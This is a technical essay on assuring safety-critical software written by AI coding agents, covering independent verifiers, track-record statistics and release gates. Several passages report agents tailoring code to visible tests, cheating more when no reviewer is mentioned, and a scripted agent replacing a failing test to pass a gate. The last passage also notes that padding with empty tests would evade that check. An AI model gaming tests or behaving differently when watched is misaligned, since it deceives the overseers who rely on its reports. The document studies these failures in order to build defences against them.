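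The studies differ on how much changing the programming language helps. Pairing model-written C++ and Java programs helped greatly on one of Almeida and colleagues' problems, but using different languages helped only modestly in Nogueira and colleagues' study and did not prevent the geometric mistake in Ron and colleagues'. A new language may prevent mistakes about the size of numbers or the use of a library, but an agent that misunderstands the problem can make the same mistake, such as starting the 50 ms at the wrong moment, in any language.

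### Keeping the builder and the verifier apart

These studies compare programs with one another, whereas C4 is about an author and a checker. Sion and April's experiment, from October 2026, tests that relationship more directly. They begin with four gaps between what people need and what software does in service. For the overspeed trip, examples would be:

- **Requirement gap:** the specification starts the 50 ms at a different moment from the one the safety engineers intended.
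- **Conformance gap:** the program never resets its count, although the specification says it must.
- **Evaluation gap:** the program passes the tests that the builder can see but violates the specification on other inputs.
- **Model gap:** the real sensor sends invalid samples, which nobody expected.

Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. Sion and April address the evaluation gap by hiding the verifier's tests from the builder, since agents sometimes tailor programs to tests. Addressing the remaining two gaps requires a person to approve what the verifier must demonstrate, and feedback from operation to correct wrong assumptions about the environment.

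In this scheme, the builder's own tests never count as evidence. The verifier writes tests from the specification before seeing the program, and cannot change them afterwards. It then reads the program and adds tests aimed at weak spots. If a test fails, the builder receives an example of the wrong behaviour but not the test code. The verifier never repairs anything, because it would then become a second builder. A person decides whether to release the software, using a report that also lists what remains unverified.

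The experiment used three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings and equipment loans. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. To measure how good the tests were, the researchers used 46 faulty versions of correct reference programs. Each contained one inserted fault that the tests supplied to the builder did not catch. The table shows the share of faults that each set of tests detected, averaged over the five runs:

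| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Bookings | Loans | All 46 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model in a fresh session, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model in a fresh session, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model in a fresh session, specification first and then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
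| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The builder's tests tended to miss interactions that its code handled correctly. For example, the payment service attaches a key to each request to recognise repeats. The builder tied the keys to the user, as the specification required, but never tested this. If somebody later tied them to the login session, a user who logged in again and retried a payment could pay twice. The builder's tests never detected that fault or a similar one, while the full same-model verifier detected them in 6 of 10 attempts.

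Working from the specification alone also exposed gaps in it. In 8 of 10 runs, the same-model verifier flagged the question of whether an empty key was valid, which the researchers had deliberately left open. Neither the builder nor GPT-5.5 ever flagged it.

A second provider may still be useful, even though GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder's own tests. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may be the weaker tester. It also used only about half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the full same-model verifier.

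A more serious limitation is that the builder's finished programs were correct in all 15 runs. The 46 faults came instead from the researchers and two other models. The experiment therefore could not show whether a verifier repeats the builder's misreadings, which is the main worry behind C4. It did show that a fresh session writes tests that the builder left out. The one hint of a shared blind spot was a fault in the loans service that the builder's tests and all the same-model verifiers missed in every run, and GPT-5.5 missed it too.

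A defect in the researchers' test software also affected the results. The software ran every test without input values, so tests that needed them failed on any program. The researchers had counted 323 verifier tests as invalid and left them out of the detection figures, but 282 of these were invalid because of the defect. Correcting it raised the full same-model verifier's score slightly, to 96.1%.

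The defect did more damage to release decisions. The full same-model verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 even after the correction. In one run the builder identified the cause and refused to change its code. The software that runs the checks is a tool under C1 and should be tested on a program known to be correct.

### People as the independent check

A person could check the code instead of a second model, and the results for mixed pairs suggest that people and models tend to make different mistakes. The main difficulty is how much code a person can review. A reviewer who carefully reads 200 lines an hour for four hours a day needs about 62 working days to read a 50,000-line program. Davis and colleagues' project had about 200 changes a day, so spending 15 minutes on each would take about 50 hours for every day of changes.

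*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) cites a finding that review times were 91% longer with AI coding tools, and a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. The software company Atlassian found that human feedback was a major cost when it deployed coding agents. These findings concern time and cost, but an argument for C4 needs evidence of what share of faults reviewers miss, and whether they miss more when the code is fluent.

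Human reviewers may share an agent's mistakes. Reviewers may treat untidy code as a sign that its author was confused, but an agent's code can look equally tidy whether or not the agent understood the requirement. The agent also supplies an explanation, and a reviewer who reads it first may accept its interpretation of the 50 ms requirement without noticing that there was another. The reviewer's misses would then be correlated with the agent's, and the main advantage of using a person would be lost.

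Kang suggests recording how long reviews take and how often reviewers change anything. These records would expose a reviewer who approves 500 lines in two minutes, but they cannot show that a slow reviewer understood the code. Kang also proposes reserving the closest human oversight for code with serious consequences, and estimates that this would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agentic coding. Kang calculated this estimate for regulated businesses such as banks, where much of the code is low-risk, whereas nearly all the code in a safety function would need the closest oversight.

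### Which kinds of separation help

So far, the evidence is strongest for having a fresh session write tests from the specification before it sees the code. This requires few resources, and it found faults and open questions that the builder had missed. There is better evidence that it remedies forgotten tests than that it remedies misunderstandings.

Using a different model as the verifier is a sensible further precaution against misunderstandings, because programs from the same model fail together more often. But if a developer replaces a good verifier with a weaker one from another company, the loss in quality may outweigh the benefit of using a different model. Adding the second model's tests to the first's is safer, since extra tests cannot reduce the number of faults detected. They will cause more false alarms, which somebody has to resolve by checking the specification.

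People's limited time is most useful where a shared misunderstanding would do the most harm. For the overspeed trip, an engineer could write down the correct response to a dozen sequences of samples before reading any of the agent's work. This might take an hour, and it would catch a 50 ms limit measured from the wrong point, even if every model had made the same mistake.

Agents can write extra versions of a program inexpensively, and comparing them can expose faults and gaps in the requirement, as can repeated runs with different seeds. A developer could run several agents' versions of the trip on a million random sequences and investigate any disagreement. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the versions may share a mistake.

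A developer can also measure the correlation between two checkers' misses instead of assuming it. Suppose a project inserts 200 faults, and the builder's tests miss 30 while the verifier's miss 20. If the misses were independent, about three faults would escape both. If 12 escape both, the developer should not multiply the two miss rates in the assurance case. The inserted faults should include plausible misreadings of the requirement, because two models are most likely to share those mistakes.

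## What an agent's past record shows about its next output

Tests, proofs and independent checkers all miss some faults, so an assurance case is stronger if the code's author introduced few. Claim C5 in the overspeed example, that competent authors followed the plan and recorded problems and changes, covers this. A developer can plan and record an agent's work at least as thoroughly as a person's, so the difficulty is in showing that the agent is competent. Engineers show competence through their training and experience, and the obvious substitute for an agent is its record on earlier jobs.

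### Why standards count process as evidence

Testing alone can sometimes show that a function is safe enough, without evidence about how its authors worked, if the function is rarely called on. For such a function, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure are enough for SIL 4. A function that runs continuously needs far more evidence.

Suppose a program fails dangerously at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. Its chance of running for *t* hours without such a failure is e^(−*λt*). If *λ* is 10⁻⁸, the SIL 4 limit, and *t* is 300 million hours, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. A worse program would have an even smaller chance, so an engineer who observes such a run can claim with 95% confidence that the program meets the limit. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the hours for each SIL, and the last column converts them to years:

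| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one copy of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A thousand copies running side by side would still need 34 years to reach the SIL 4 figure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aviation target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single system that just met this target would run for an average of over a million years before failing. They also examined reliability growth models, a possible shortcut that extrapolates from how a program's failure rate drops as programmers fix its faults. They fitted such a model to data from six programs. Just finding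 the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

The shortcut fails because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair improves the program less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

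They also show that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the engineer knows nothing else about it, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An engineer who needs a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 must more or less believe before the test begins that the program will reach a million. That belief usually comes from the development process, because planned, controlled work by competent people should leave fewer hidden faults.

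### Techniques in place of failure rates

*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the integrity levels in IEC 61508 to guidelines from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The HSE's engineers thought nobody could treat software failures as probabilities, so they graded software by level instead. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* gives the IEC's explanation that hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails only because of how people built or used it, so the standard grades software by technique instead of by rate.

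Bishop suggests a way to connect the techniques to the rates, which IEC 61508 does not do. Suppose a program starts with *N* dangerous faults, runs for *T* hours under realistic conditions, and its developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Its dangerous failure rate is then at most *N*/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718. After 10,000 hours, the SIL 4 limit requires *N* to be below about 0.0003. A program can't contain a fraction of a fault, so the development process must have at least a 99.97% chance of producing a program with no dangerous faults. For SIL 1, the chance must be at least 73%.

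In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini likewise argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good practice is evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence that it fails at a particular rate. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what following its recommendations entitled them to claim. Hardly anyone had collected data on whether the recommended practices worked.

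In a real example from Bishop, a team developed 200,000 lines of code with a process that complied with SIL 1. The team found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and probably missed one or two more dangerous ones. By Bishop's formula, the software might fail dangerously every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 allows one such failure in 100,000 hours. The software then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and other protection made the system safe enough. A 10,000-line program developed with the same process would probably have met the SIL 1 limit. The number of faults grows with the length of the program, so an agent that writes three times as much code as necessary may leave three times as many faults, even if it leaves no more faults per line than a person would.

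### A record of 1,000 modules

Suppose an agent has written 1,000 modules and nobody has found a serious defect in any of them. If each module has a probability *q* of containing one, the chance of such a record is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the defect rate. At that rate, a new system of 500 modules would have a 78% chance of containing at least one serious defect.

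The bound is the worst rate that is reasonably plausible given the record, and the true rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper includes a less pessimistic calculation. For someone with no prior opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 good modules, the next has about a 0.1% chance of a serious defect. By the same reasoning, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the next 500 modules has a serious defect.

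They intended this formula for development methods, which rarely have long records. After ten successful projects, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing. An agent can build up a longer record than any human team, which is the best argument for using one. But to lower the 78% to 5%, somebody would have to check about 29,000 modules and find no serious defect in any of them.

The calculation depends on four doubtful assumptions: that people would have noticed any defects, that the new tasks resemble the old ones, that modules go wrong independently, and that the agent has not changed.

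### Unnoticed defects and unfamiliar tasks

A module that mishandles invalid speed samples has a clean record until a sensor sends one. If the checks would have revealed only half of the serious defects, the upper bound on the defect rate doubles to 0.6%. At that rate, the 500-module system has a 95% chance of containing at least one serious defect. Time in service does not reliably reveal the defects that checks miss. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

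The mix of tasks matters just as much. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 modules had to meet a time limit. The agent then has a record of only 50 modules like the overspeed trip, and the upper bound is 5.8%. Engineers have no accepted way to decide which old tasks count as similar. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that flies it by wire, and conclude that no convincing measure of similarity exists. Similarity is even harder to judge for an agent, because it may write quite different programs for two requests that look alike to an engineer.

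### Faults that modules share

Modules by the same author may all contain the same mistake. Suppose the 1,000 modules come from ten projects, each with its own file of standing instructions for the agent. A misleading sentence in one of these files would spoil every module in that project. For that kind of fault, the developer has observed only ten cases, so the upper bound on its probability is 26% per project.

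A weakness in the model can cause the same mistake in many places. In Ron and colleagues' repetition of the Knight and Leveson experiment, many different agents made the same geometric mistake. A record of tasks that never involved that geometry would not have revealed the weakness, and the first system that did involve it might have contained the mistake in several places.

### Changes to the agent

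Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer who can check 1,000 modules per model will have a record of at most 1,000 modules for any version, and would need about six years to check 29,000 across all versions. A new model is usually better on average, but it may not be better at the tasks in a particular project.

An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions and tools. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, stricter instructions almost stopped the same model, GPT-5, from cheating on short tasks. A record should therefore cover one combination of model, instructions, scaffold and tools. If any of them changes, the developer needs a reason to believe that the old results still apply.

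An agent's results vary between runs even when nothing else changes. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, Claude put behaviour in the wrong program in some runs but not in others. An agent that succeeds at a task 60% of the time has a 22% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so a few successful demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. The calculation for 1,000 modules allows for this variation if the developer counts every attempt, including discarded versions.

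### Behaviour under evaluation

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. In Ghosh's experiment, mentioning a human reviewer cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's cheating on impossible tasks from 37% to 10%. If the tidy tasks in a trial led an agent to conclude that somebody would review its work, the trial might understate its everyday rate of cheating by a similar amount. Ghosh told the model about the reviewer, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would reach that conclusion by itself.

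A longer trial does not help with this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in trials. A better approach is to hide the trial in ordinary work, for example by adding prepared tasks to a project's normal queue, with the same repository and style of request.

### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508 allows a component to be accepted as "proven in use" if it has operated for long enough without dangerous failures. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) lists the minimum a user must have, including recorded hours of use, evidence that the applications are clearly comparable, and a record of every revision of the device's built-in software. According to an explanation that Omron reproduces, if the new conditions of use differ in any way, the user has to show by analysis and testing that hidden faults are still sufficiently unlikely.

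*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) describes a hypothetical temperature sensor that seems to easily meet the SIL 1 requirement of 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred units have run the same software for a year, for a total of over half a million hours without one. Then the supplier has to replace some chips, and a new customer installs the sensor where extreme heat occurs daily instead of only in rare emergencies. The new chips report four problems at once, which the software has never had to deal with. Its error log overflows, and the sensor fails about once every two weeks.

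The count of hours was correct, but the inputs had changed, although an assessor had judged them similar enough. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that future inputs must occur with the same frequencies as the recorded ones, and that the record must include every failure. They mention software that soon stopped working properly when assessors jammed satellite navigation signals, although its developers had been sure that it did not depend on them.

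An agent fits these conditions much worse than a temperature sensor does. Its inputs are requests and repositories, which hardly ever repeat, and its failures are defects that may stay hidden for years. More fundamentally, a proven-in-use claim concerns a fixed product, and each program that an agent writes is a new product. The overspeed controller's program could build up its own record of use. If 1,000 installed controllers each faced one real overspeed a year and none failed, a year's record would show with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than 0.3% of demands, which is within SIL 2. That evidence would not extend to the next program the same agent writes.

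In Ladkin's story, once the supplier fixes the fault, the new version has to start its record again. A customer who needs SIL 2 would have to wait years for it to reach the 3 million hours, so the customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but meets the formal requirements for its development process. The standard allows the assessor to approve this. A developer who measures an agent honestly could similarly lose business to one who only describes a well-managed process.

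### How people are accepted as competent

No employer asks a programmer for a record of 1,000 modules without a serious defect, and standards accept people on much softer evidence, so it may seem unfair to ask this of an agent. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* advise companies to start managing competence, document it and review it regularly, and warn that poor competence is often a substantial problem in functional safety. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries, has competence requirements for individuals, departments and organisations.

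Examiners and managers can judge people on softer evidence, such as a few hours of questions, partly because people's abilities come in familiar combinations. An engineer who can explain why the speed counter resets will probably also notice that the requirement doesn't cover invalid samples. Agents' abilities are not connected in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, agents passed nearly all the tests of single features but failed many tests that combined features.

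People differ from one another, which limits the damage from any one person's misconceptions. But thousands of companies may use the same model, so the same mistake could enter all their products in the same month.

Direct comparisons have not settled whether people or models write more secure code. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that their conclusions contradict each other. In one study, a single person wrote all the human code. Several other studies gave models advantages or tasks that the people did not have. Egli and Balebako also point out that both people and models can produce different code when given the same task twice, so a fair comparison needs many attempts by each.

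*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can establish an agent's trustworthiness once and for all. The same is true of people, but an engineer's abilities rarely change overnight, while a supplier can replace an agent's model between two tasks. However, a developer can test an agent much more thoroughly than they could test a human engineer, for example by giving it the same task 20 times or 300 tasks in a weekend.

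### Conservative Bayesian methods

A developer usually knows something about an agent before the count begins, such as how similar models performed. Bayesian inference combines such prior beliefs with new observations, but it normally requires a probability for every possible defect rate, which few people could honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs that the developer can justify. It uses the least favourable result from all the sets of probabilities consistent with those beliefs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early paper on the idea.

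Suppose the developer has some confidence that the agent's defect rate is at most 0.01%, and no other opinion. In the least favourable case, the rest of the probability lies just above 0.3%, because an agent that narrowly misses the target is the bad agent most likely to produce 1,000 good modules by luck. The table shows the result:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 0.01% | Least favourable confidence, after 1,000 good modules, that it is at most 0.3% |
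|---|---|
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same record convinces someone who already had good reasons to trust the agent, but not someone who had almost none. The developer should therefore write those reasons down so that a reviewer can challenge them.

This reasoning also helps when the model changes. A developer who is 95% confident in the old version, and 80% confident that the new version is no worse, can be at least 75% confident in the new one. The old record still provides some evidence, and new results can raise the figure again. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how researchers have used more refined versions of this reasoning to assess modified vehicles and to test how much a claim depends on assuming independent outcomes.

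One study of software that decides whether an autonomous vehicle should intervene compared logs that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers with logs that record only that a failure occurred. The less detailed logs could lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tried to use them cautiously. A record of an agent's work should likewise state each defect's type and what it could have caused.

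### What a version-specific trial could support

Before a project begins, a developer could run an acceptance trial on one version of an agent, keeping the model, instructions, scaffold and tools fixed. Engineers would draw the tasks at random from work like the project's, decide in advance what a correct result looks like, and include some ambiguous requirements and wrong tests. They would count the first attempt at every task. If the developer adjusted the instructions after a failure, the engineers would have to restart the count with new tasks.

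Suppose the agent completes 300 such tasks without a serious defect. The 95% upper bound is then 1%, which is far too high to justify using its code unchecked, but the result can still support C5. Suppose a system has 50 modules and later checks catch 99% of serious defects. On average, at most 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005 serious defects would remain. With 10,000 hours of realistic operation, Bishop's formula allows 0.027 dangerous faults for SIL 2 and 0.0027 for SIL 3, so the figures would support a claim of SIL 2 but not SIL 3. If the checks caught only 90%, the figures would support no more than SIL 1.

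The result depends heavily on the 99%, which the developer would have to measure on the kinds of mistake this agent makes. The trial would help with that, since any defects it reveals show what the checkers should look for. It would also expose a bad agent quickly. If the engineers notice every defect, an agent with a 5% defect rate has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing 300 tasks without one.

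A second layer of protection would make the exact rate less important. In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argues that a system can be safe in the long term even if its software initially fails as often as once in 1,000 hours. The system needs a fallback that prevents disaster, few dangerous faults, and developers who usually fix the faults that appear. The motor's fallback could be a purely mechanical overspeed trip. This would protect people from the agent's mistakes without anyone having to predict them, but it would add hardware and maintenance.

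Most of the work in the trial is checking. At two hours per task, one engineer would need 15 weeks to check 300 tasks, which is longer than the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A developer would need several engineers, or a contract that keeps the tested version available until the project is finished.

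## Keeping evidence valid as agents change the code

Claim C6 in the overspeed example is that the evidence belongs to the released version. Developers can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes if the program has stopped changing. But if an agent edits one line after the tests, the hashes no longer match, and strictly speaking the test results all describe a program that the controller will never run. Repeating all the work after each edit would be safe but wasteful, so developers need a way to decide which evidence is still valid.

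### Configuration management and change impact analysis

The 61508 Association's checklist requires configuration management, which keeps track of versions, for requirements, design documents, test results and verification documents as well as source code. The requirement also covers every tool that developers use to create or test the software, which presumably includes a coding agent. In aviation, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) tell the agency's engineers to confirm, before an official test, that all the records match the current software.

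A change impact analysis determines what a change could affect and what the developer must verify again. The FAA's circular calls for one when a developer modifies software approved under an older edition of the standard. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds that the analysis should start from a named release and cover requirements, design, code, hardware, configuration data, processes and tools, including new tool versions. It should also cover items that the change affects without modifying them. For example, a slower sensor driver could delay the contactor even though nobody changed the trip routine.

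IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis too, but gives no guidance on how to do one, as Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, point out. They propose these steps:

1. Follow the trace links from the change to the affected code, documents, tests and earlier hazard analyses.
2. Assess the risks of making the change, and of not making it.
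3. Involve people who know the code, the tests, the users and the application.
4. Plan the inspections and tests that the change makes necessary.
5. Review afterwards what worked.

They know of products whose approval was delayed by months or even years because the analysis was inadequate, and they warn that the analysis is extremely difficult and costly without trace links. With an agent, the links may exist but be false. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, some passing tests exercised different code from the code that seemed to implement the requirement. An analysis that followed such a link would select the wrong tests.

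### Hundreds of small changes

This procedure suits a team that approves a version, leaves it alone for months and then analyses a batch of changes. In Davis and colleagues' project, agents made about 200 changes a day. If the analysis wrongly kept outdated evidence for 1% of changes, that project would have about two such errors a day, while a team making five changes a week would have about two in 40 weeks.

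A developer can avoid much of this by letting the agents finish editing before collecting the final evidence. Automated tests and proof checks are easy to repeat, but nobody can reread 50,000 lines for every release. Myklebust and colleagues suggest that teams working in cycles of a few weeks should check each requested change for safety effects before starting on it, and log the result. This check would miss changes that an agent makes without a request.

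Two methods published in September 2026 automate part of the work. Assay identifies evidence that has gone out of date, and assurance envelopes show whether the remaining evidence is enough.

### Assay: claims that lapse when the code changes

Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, attach each claim about a program to a hash of the code it depends on. Their tool works as follows:

1. It groups the files into modules, by directory, and computes a hash of each module's contents.
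2. It reads the import statements to find out which modules use which others.
3. For each module, it combines the module's own hash with those of everything the module depends on, directly or indirectly. The result is the module's "cone hash".
4. When an agent claims that the tests pass, the tool stores the claim with the test command, its exit code, the number of tests and the current cone hash.
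5. After an edit, it recomputes the hashes. If the cone hash has changed, the claim is stale.

Suppose the trip routine imports the sensor driver but not the display module. Editing the driver changes the trip routine's cone hash, so the claim that the trip tests pass is no longer valid, even though the trip routine itself is unchanged. Editing the display module leaves that claim valid.

A conventional program with no language model then decides whether a change can be merged into the main code. It accepts only fresh, signed claims that someone other than their author has approved. A minor change must pass tests on the edited modules. A change that reaches more modules, or riskier ones, must also pass tests on everything that depends on them, then a style check and a scan for leaked passwords, and finally get a person's approval.

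Tiwari and colleagues tested the hashes by simulating random edits to five public repositories. With four edited modules, the cone hashes flagged between 7.9% and 81.9% of the claims for re-verification. Hashing each module by itself flagged fewer claims but missed between 23% and 68% of those that needed re-verification. The cone hashes flagged the smallest share in a repository of 195 modules, most of them independent documentation examples. They would probably save much less work in control software, whose parts depend heavily on one another. The comparison can't show whether cone hashes miss anything, because the import graph used to compute them also determined which claims needed re-verification.

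The researchers also scripted 12 scenarios for the gate. It accepted the three honest ones and blocked the nine dishonest ones. In one dishonest scenario, an agent broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault, and got a careless reviewer's approval. The gate blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. An agent that added enough empty tests to keep the number up would get past this check. The people who designed the checks also wrote the scenarios, so an outsider might well find other ways through.

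The hashes miss two kinds of change that matter for safety software. First, one module can affect another without an import between them. If the display module occupies the processor for too long, the trip may miss its 50 ms limit, but its cone hash will not change. Second, the hashes cover only files in the repository. If a compiler outside the repository is replaced, every claim stays marked as fresh, whereas the FAA's best practices would require an analysis.

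### Assurance envelopes: which evidence is enough

Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, starts from a list of properties that must hold after a change, called obligations. Each item of evidence establishes some obligations directly. Rules establish others, and a rule may need several premises at once. To check a selection of evidence, a program first collects every obligation that the selection establishes directly. It then applies the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. The selection is sufficient if the resulting set contains every required obligation:

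*R* ⊆ *Cn*(*S*)

where *S* is the selected evidence, *Cn*(*S*) is everything that follows from it under the rules, and *R* is the set of required obligations. The assurance envelope is the cheapest sufficient selection.

Goswami's basic example has evidence for *a*, evidence for *b*, and the rule that *a* and *b* together imply *c*. If *c* is required, neither item is sufficient by itself, but the two together are. For the overspeed trip, the letters could mean:

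- *a*: the program gives the command to open within 20 ms of the third high sample.
- *b*: the contactor opens within 25 ms of the command.
- *c*: the contactor opens within 50 ms of the third high sample.

A test of the whole controller might establish *c* directly. The program would then choose whichever route costs less.

An argument becomes unsound when premises that support a claim only together are each treated as enough alone. Goswami compared the method with a simplified version that makes this mistake, using 267 evaluations on computer-generated graphs. In all 135 evaluations from the four families of graphs that required joint premises, the simplified version reported support that did not exist. It made no such error in the other 132. Because the simplified version drops joint premises by design, the result is not an estimate of how often real projects make the mistake, but it is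 a useful warning about traceability databases that record only that a test "supports" a requirement.

Goswami also built a few small graphs by hand from the results of earlier coding-agent runs. One Rust program had passed its build and local checks but failed a check on longer sequences of events. When a task required correct behaviour over such sequences, the method reported that no sufficient selection existed. That result is more helpful to a reviewer than a long list of passed checks, none of which establishes the required behaviour.

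Another of Goswami's graphs concerned a version of the game Pong. Under a requirement added later, the horizontal part of the ball's velocity had to be at least 0.5 of its total speed. According to the project's documentation, the figure was 0.481 before a repair and 0.500 after it, yet the 21 existing tests passed throughout. Their results remained valid evidence in the graph, but none of the tests checked the new requirement, which needed one more item of evidence.

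The method found the missing item only because somebody had added the new requirement to the list. It takes the obligations, the rules and the current validity of each item of evidence as given. Assay could supply some of the validity information, but its list of required claims is generic. It can require that tests pass, but not that one of them test the 50 ms limit. Neither study measured whether agents write better code with its method or whether fewer defects reach users.

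### Release gates based on recorded evidence

Evidence can also go out of date between approval and release. An engineer might approve one version of the trip, and an agent might then correct a "small problem" just before somebody loads the program onto the controller. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a gate that rechecks the program's hash, the rules in force and the approval immediately before release.

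Under this proposal, evidence counts only if it refers to the exact program and rules, and only for properties that its source can establish. A unit test, for example, cannot establish that a person gave approval. One passing result cannot cancel a failure on the same claim. The acceptance criteria stay fixed during verification, so nobody can relax a criterion because the program failed it.

Each item also lists what would invalidate it, such as a change to the source code, a requirement, a tool, the hardware or the AI model. If a new circuit board moves a sensor to a different pin, the tests that depend on that pin are no longer valid, but an approved requirement may still be. If the list of dependencies is incomplete, the developer must re-verify more. This rule is sensible for safety software and would partly make up for dependencies that Assay cannot detect.

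Koch has tested the rules on prepared scenarios but not in a working project. The proposal explicitly excludes incorrect requirements that people have already accepted, so a gate could follow the rules and still release a program that starts the 50 ms interval at the wrong moment.

### Assurance cases that update themselves

Connecting such checks to the argument produces a dynamic assurance case, which changes along with the system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues. A later version of their approach updates the probabilities behind the argument using counts of events in service.

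Other researchers focus on changes to the software. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) marks which claims in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram a later change may reopen, and estimates the cost of new evidence for each. Once the evidence exists, the claim gets a new label and version number. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) argues that software can analyse the effect of a change if the case is written in formal logic, whereas analysing an informal case by hand is laborious and error-prone.

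The main objection to automatic updating is that it keeps the diagram current without anyone rethinking the argument. Suppose the case for the overspeed trip relies on the warrant that only the trip routine and the stop button control the contactor. An agent then adds a remote restart function that can close the contactor. The trip tests run again and pass, and the diagram shows fresh evidence under every claim, but the warrant is now false. Because the case carries today's date, readers have less reason to suspect it is outdated than if it had last been approved a year ago.

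The objection applies most strongly to designs that replace human approval of changes with an automated policy, such as the one Zhao proposes for AI systems in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*. It applies less to *Towards Continuous Assurance*, because people can handle the high-stakes claims while automation maintains the others. But somebody has to recognise in advance which claims are high-stakes, and they might mistake the remote restart for a convenience feature.

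Developers can reduce the problem by making warrants lapse, not only evidence. For the overspeed trip, a tool could list every routine that can command the contactor and reopen the warrant whenever that list changes. An engineer would then have to reread the argument for the remote restart, but not for a new display font. Reopening every warrant after every edit would work badly, because people who receive 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

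### One edit to the overspeed trip

Suppose the approved trip resets its count after an invalid sample, and invalid samples from a loose connector have been keeping it from activating. An agent changes one line so that an invalid sample leaves the count unchanged. The compiler, hardware and agent version stay the same.

| Evidence | After the edit |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis behind 3,600 rpm and 50 ms | Still valid |
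| Safety review of the rule for invalid samples | Out of date, because the rule is different |
| Proof about the source code | Out of date; engineers must first put the new rule in the specification |
| Results of the software tests | Out of date; most tests can run again as they are, but a person must correct any that expect a reset |
| Analysis of the program's longest running time | Out of date |
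| Tests of how fast the contactor opens on command | Still valid |
| Records for the compiler and test equipment | Still valid |
| Reviews of modules that neither use nor affect the trip | Still valid |

In the earlier example, the change removes the support for *a* but not for *b*. To restore *c*, the developer needs a new proof or new test results showing that the changed program gives the command when it should, and a new timing analysis showing that the command comes within 20 ms. Nobody has to test the contactor again. Assay would automatically mark the old test results as stale, but it would mark the safety review as stale only if somebody had recorded that review as a claim about the trip's module.

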